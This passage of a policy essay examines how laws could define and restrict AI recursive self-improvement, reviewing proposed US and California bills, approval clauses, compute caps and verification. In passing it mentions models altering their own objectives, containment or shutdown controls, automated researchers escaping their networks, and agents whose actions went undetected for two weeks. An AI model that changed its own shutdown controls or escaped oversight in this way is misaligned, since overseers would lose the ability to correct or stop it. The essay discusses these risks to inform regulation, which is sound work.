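Claude contributed to all of Anthropic's results without rewriting itself. Staff and automated reviewers checked the code it added to the company's repositories, and what they learned informed new training runs. Anthropic could have reported the same figures if it had write-protected every released model, as in the example of Model 1.

Self-editing isn't part of Anthropic's warning threshold either. As Cotra explains, the company's safety policy considers the threshold met when overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

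The debate has therefore moved from whether an AI may edit its own code to how much AI research AI systems may do. Lorica (2026) responded to METR's findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* by asking what counts as AI-driven self-improvement and what a meaningful independent evaluation would require. Tadepalli concludes from his calculation that if compute for experiments explains so much of the acceleration, regulators have a stronger case for restricting that compute.

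## What a law against self-improvement would have to define

A law against self-improvement has to define what a company may not do clearly enough that the company's engineers and a judge would agree on what is prohibited. Legislators in Washington and Sacramento have begun proposing such laws. The definitions available to them stop sounding sensible when applied to ordinary work at an AI company.

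### Four definitions, five cases

A legal definition of self-improvement would have to include or exclude each of these five activities. An assistant saves a note that its user likes short answers. A developer fine-tunes a model, training it further on its own answers after a checker has graded them. An agent rewrites its scaffold. An engineer merges training code that an AI wrote. A team of AI agents designs and trains a successor system with little help from people.

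Anyone worried about an intelligence explosion would want the law to catch the last of these, and hardly anyone would want it to catch the first. Here is how four possible definitions of self-improvement handle them:

| Activity | A system changes its own code | A system changes its own weights | A system changes any part of itself, memory included | AI contributes to making better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
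| Assistant saves a note | No | No | Yes | No |
| Developer fine-tunes a model on its own graded answers | No | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| Agent rewrites its scaffold | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer merges AI-written training code | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI agents train a successor | No | No | No | Yes |
| Overall | Too little | Too little | Too much and too little | Too much |

A ban on a system modifying its own code would cover only an agent that rewrites its scaffold, and it might not cover even that. A company could argue that the system is the model and the scaffold is just a tool. It could also have the agent write each new version to a separate file, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, so that no program alters itself.

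The developer's training program, not the model, changes the model's weights. The meaning of "own" is also unclear, because a developer can train a copy and keep the original. If the copy doesn't count as the same system, the law would forbid almost nothing that companies do.

A rule against changing any part of the system would cover the assistant's note but still not the successor. Legislators could exempt memory, but notes can hold more than preferences. An agent might save a script that runs quick tests before slow ones, along with an instruction to use it every time. The script is code, and it would make the agent work better in every later session.

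Only the fourth definition covers the successor, but it also covers much routine engineering. For example, Anthropic describes a software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging flag in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two to three days. That helped Anthropic make better AI, but few people would call it the start of an intelligence explosion.

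The law could exclude such cases with a threshold, for instance by covering only AI that "substantially" speeds up research, but someone would then have to measure the speed-up. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for the company's acceleration and a guess at AI's share of it. That much uncertainty is tolerable in a risk assessment, but much less so when a company has to work out whether its staff are committing a crime.

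### "Without human approval"

Some proposals avoid the threshold by forbidding only self-improvement that happens without a person's consent. One comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so an AI could not get around it by building a successor.

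Requiring explicit approval handles the easy cases well. An engineer who merges AI-written code has approved it, and agents that start a training run nobody asked for have acted without approval. But suppose a manager reads a one-page summary, clicks "approve" and leaves the agents to work for a month. The manager has given explicit approval, but the research goes ahead almost exactly as it would have without it.

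Careful approval takes time. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the work. If checking a fix properly takes a tenth as long as writing it, checking them all would take a person almost five months. So an approval clause slows research only to the extent that people check changes carefully, and companies in a race have a strong incentive to approve them quickly.

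A rule that banned only research with no human involvement would be weaker still. It would not have restricted any of the work Anthropic measured for August 2026, because people were still supervising it.

Reviewers can take approval more seriously when they have fewer decisions to make. Large training runs are rare and expensive compared with code changes, and each leaves time for a proper review. A law could require approval before such a run, or before a new model starts doing research inside the company, and could specify what evidence the reviewer must see. It could also give the decision to someone outside the company.

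### The bills in Congress

Legislators could instead forbid systems with certain abilities, regardless of who approved them. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, took this approach in a bill they released on September 23, 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules.

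The bill's provisions on self-improvement are in a list of six "precursor" traits. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of these traits, whether for customers or for use inside a company. Del Schlangen, in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026), quotes the first trait as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is a system's capacity to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill therefore includes versions of both the broad ban and the narrow one.

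Both versions apply to what a system can do, even if nobody uses it that way. If Model 1 could automate AI research, possessing it would break the law even if its files were write-protected or, as Jeremy Howard proposed, it were kept away from the research staff. Read literally, the trait about modifying functions might also cover any coding agent that can edit its own scaffold.

Schlangen objects that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it, and that it would outlaw systems already in use. In a press release, the sponsors described today's models as ones that "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is very close to the first trait. Schlangen notes that people could argue about whether the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties cover reckless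 violations as well as intentional ones.

The missing definition matters less than Schlangen suggests, because the prohibition depends on the list of traits, not on the term RSI. Schlangen's point about current systems is stronger, though the sponsors may not consider it a flaw. They want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they presumably expect to find some in existing models. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But it would be hard to remove a model's ability to do AI research while leaving its ability to program intact, since a model that can find a bug in a shopping website can often find one in a training program.

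The sponsors argue mainly from recent failures of control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, points out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. It adds that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but had done nothing meaningful to back up those promises. Casar told reporters that relying on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't settle which abilities to ban.

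In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The bill has not become law and will lapse if still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027.

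Casar has since called for a smaller bill. In early November, the day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against RSI should be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he referred to the September bill. A skinny bill could leave out the new department and the general pause, but if it reused that bill's first precursor trait, the hardest drafting problem would remain.

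Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a Human Control Over AI Act that relies more on approval. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), it would prohibit recursive self-improvement and models that alter their own basic objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Both prohibitions would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Khanna announced the plan in late September 2026, and there appears to be no later report that he has introduced the bill.

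The narrow ban on changes to objectives and shutdown controls seems worth having. It would not stop the next model from being more capable, but it covers the changes that would make a system hardest to stop, and it would not restrict the assistant's notes. The part about recursive self-improvement still needs to define the term. Khanna's proposal would address the rubber-stamp problem by having the agency license training runs and putting independent auditors in every leading lab who report directly to the agency.

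### Regulating the research process

A law could instead monitor or slow automated research without defining a forbidden kind of system. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in the summer of 2026. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, says federal evaluators would test how well leading models do AI research on their own. They could also ask companies with government testing agreements how much of their work is completed without human review. Rough figures would be enough because they would not be used to send anyone to prison. The bill would not give the government power to stop anything.

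Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making such reports compulsory, because existing rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report. Companies would disclose how much of their research AI produces, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they decide to use an internal model more widely. They would also disclose how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running automated researchers. Economists need that breakdown to estimate r, so before anyone has to decide on a ban, the reports could help show whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

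Outside auditors could evaluate models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at power plants. Chan and colleagues would focus the strictest reporting and auditing on companies whose models are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some set level. This would again require a threshold, but companies that crossed it would face inspection rather than prosecution.

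Their stronger proposals would slow the research itself. A government could limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, or let development continue only if a company monitors its automated research well enough. It could work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research jobs. It could also require companies to run some automated researchers on isolated networks, so that neither the AI nor its weights can escape.

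California legislators are now proposing limits of this kind. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a package, dated December 7, that would set a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that state senator Josh Becker introduced that day with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest AI companies can devote to RSI, here meaning AI systems that build more capable successors. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

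The waiting period seems the better of the two limits, because it sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. A three-month wait would allow at most four generations a year, however good the automated researchers were. Legislators would still have to specify when a model counts as new, because a company could otherwise keep improving the old one.

The cap is easier to get around. A company that may use 20% of its chips for RSI can double its allowance by doubling its chips, unless the state lowers the percentage. Automated researchers may also need little computing power. By Chan and colleagues' rough estimate, a million of them would use only 5% of OpenAI's computing capacity, so a cap would probably restrict experiments much more than labour. That might be enough if experiments are as important to progress as Tadepalli's calculation suggests.

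### What a broad ban could stop, and at what cost

Under a broad ban that worked, AI would still improve, but it would no longer speed up its own development, because research labour would grow only as fast as companies could hire people.

The ban would also delay any benefits of faster progress. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Biologists could keep using existing models under a ban on automated AI research, so their only loss would be a longer wait for better ones.

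A broad ban would also stop some safety research, which is a more awkward loss. The Claude agents that studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, for example, were doing AI research. Legislators could exempt safety work, but methods that make a model more reliable often make it more useful too, and companies would have an incentive to label as much of their research as possible "safety".

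Verification may be the biggest practical obstacle. Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a meaningful pause would require well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts and ends the pause and who settles disputes. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify limits on a complex technology, but such arrangements took decades to build.

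Automated research could be even harder to detect than training. From outside, a data centre where AI agents are designing a training method may look much like one where they are writing accounting software. Inspectors would probably need to see records of the work, which companies guard closely.

Anthropic gives up little by making its offer for now, because the offer depends on a verification system that nobody has built. The company argues that if one lab paused alone, it would mostly change which lab is in front. The same argument applies to Howard's suggestion that a leading lab should stop using its best model for its own research. The argument is persuasive if a less careful rival is close behind, but less so if rivals are moving fast mainly because the leader is.

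Governments face the same problem. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, and President Trump describes AI as a race that the United States has to win. The Sanders–Casar bill and Khanna's plan would both have the US government seek international agreements. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence in Britain, though bills of that type rarely become law. Unrestricted research could also provoke rivals. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might threaten or attack an adversary first if it expected an intelligence explosion to give that adversary a decisive military lead.

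A government with the power to halt AI research could use that power selectively. Chan and colleagues give the example of badly designed rules that let a government slow every company except a favoured one. Licences, emergency pauses and caps that officials adjust each quarter all create opportunities for this. A fixed waiting period for every leading company would leave officials less discretion, but it would be harder to change if it proved too short.
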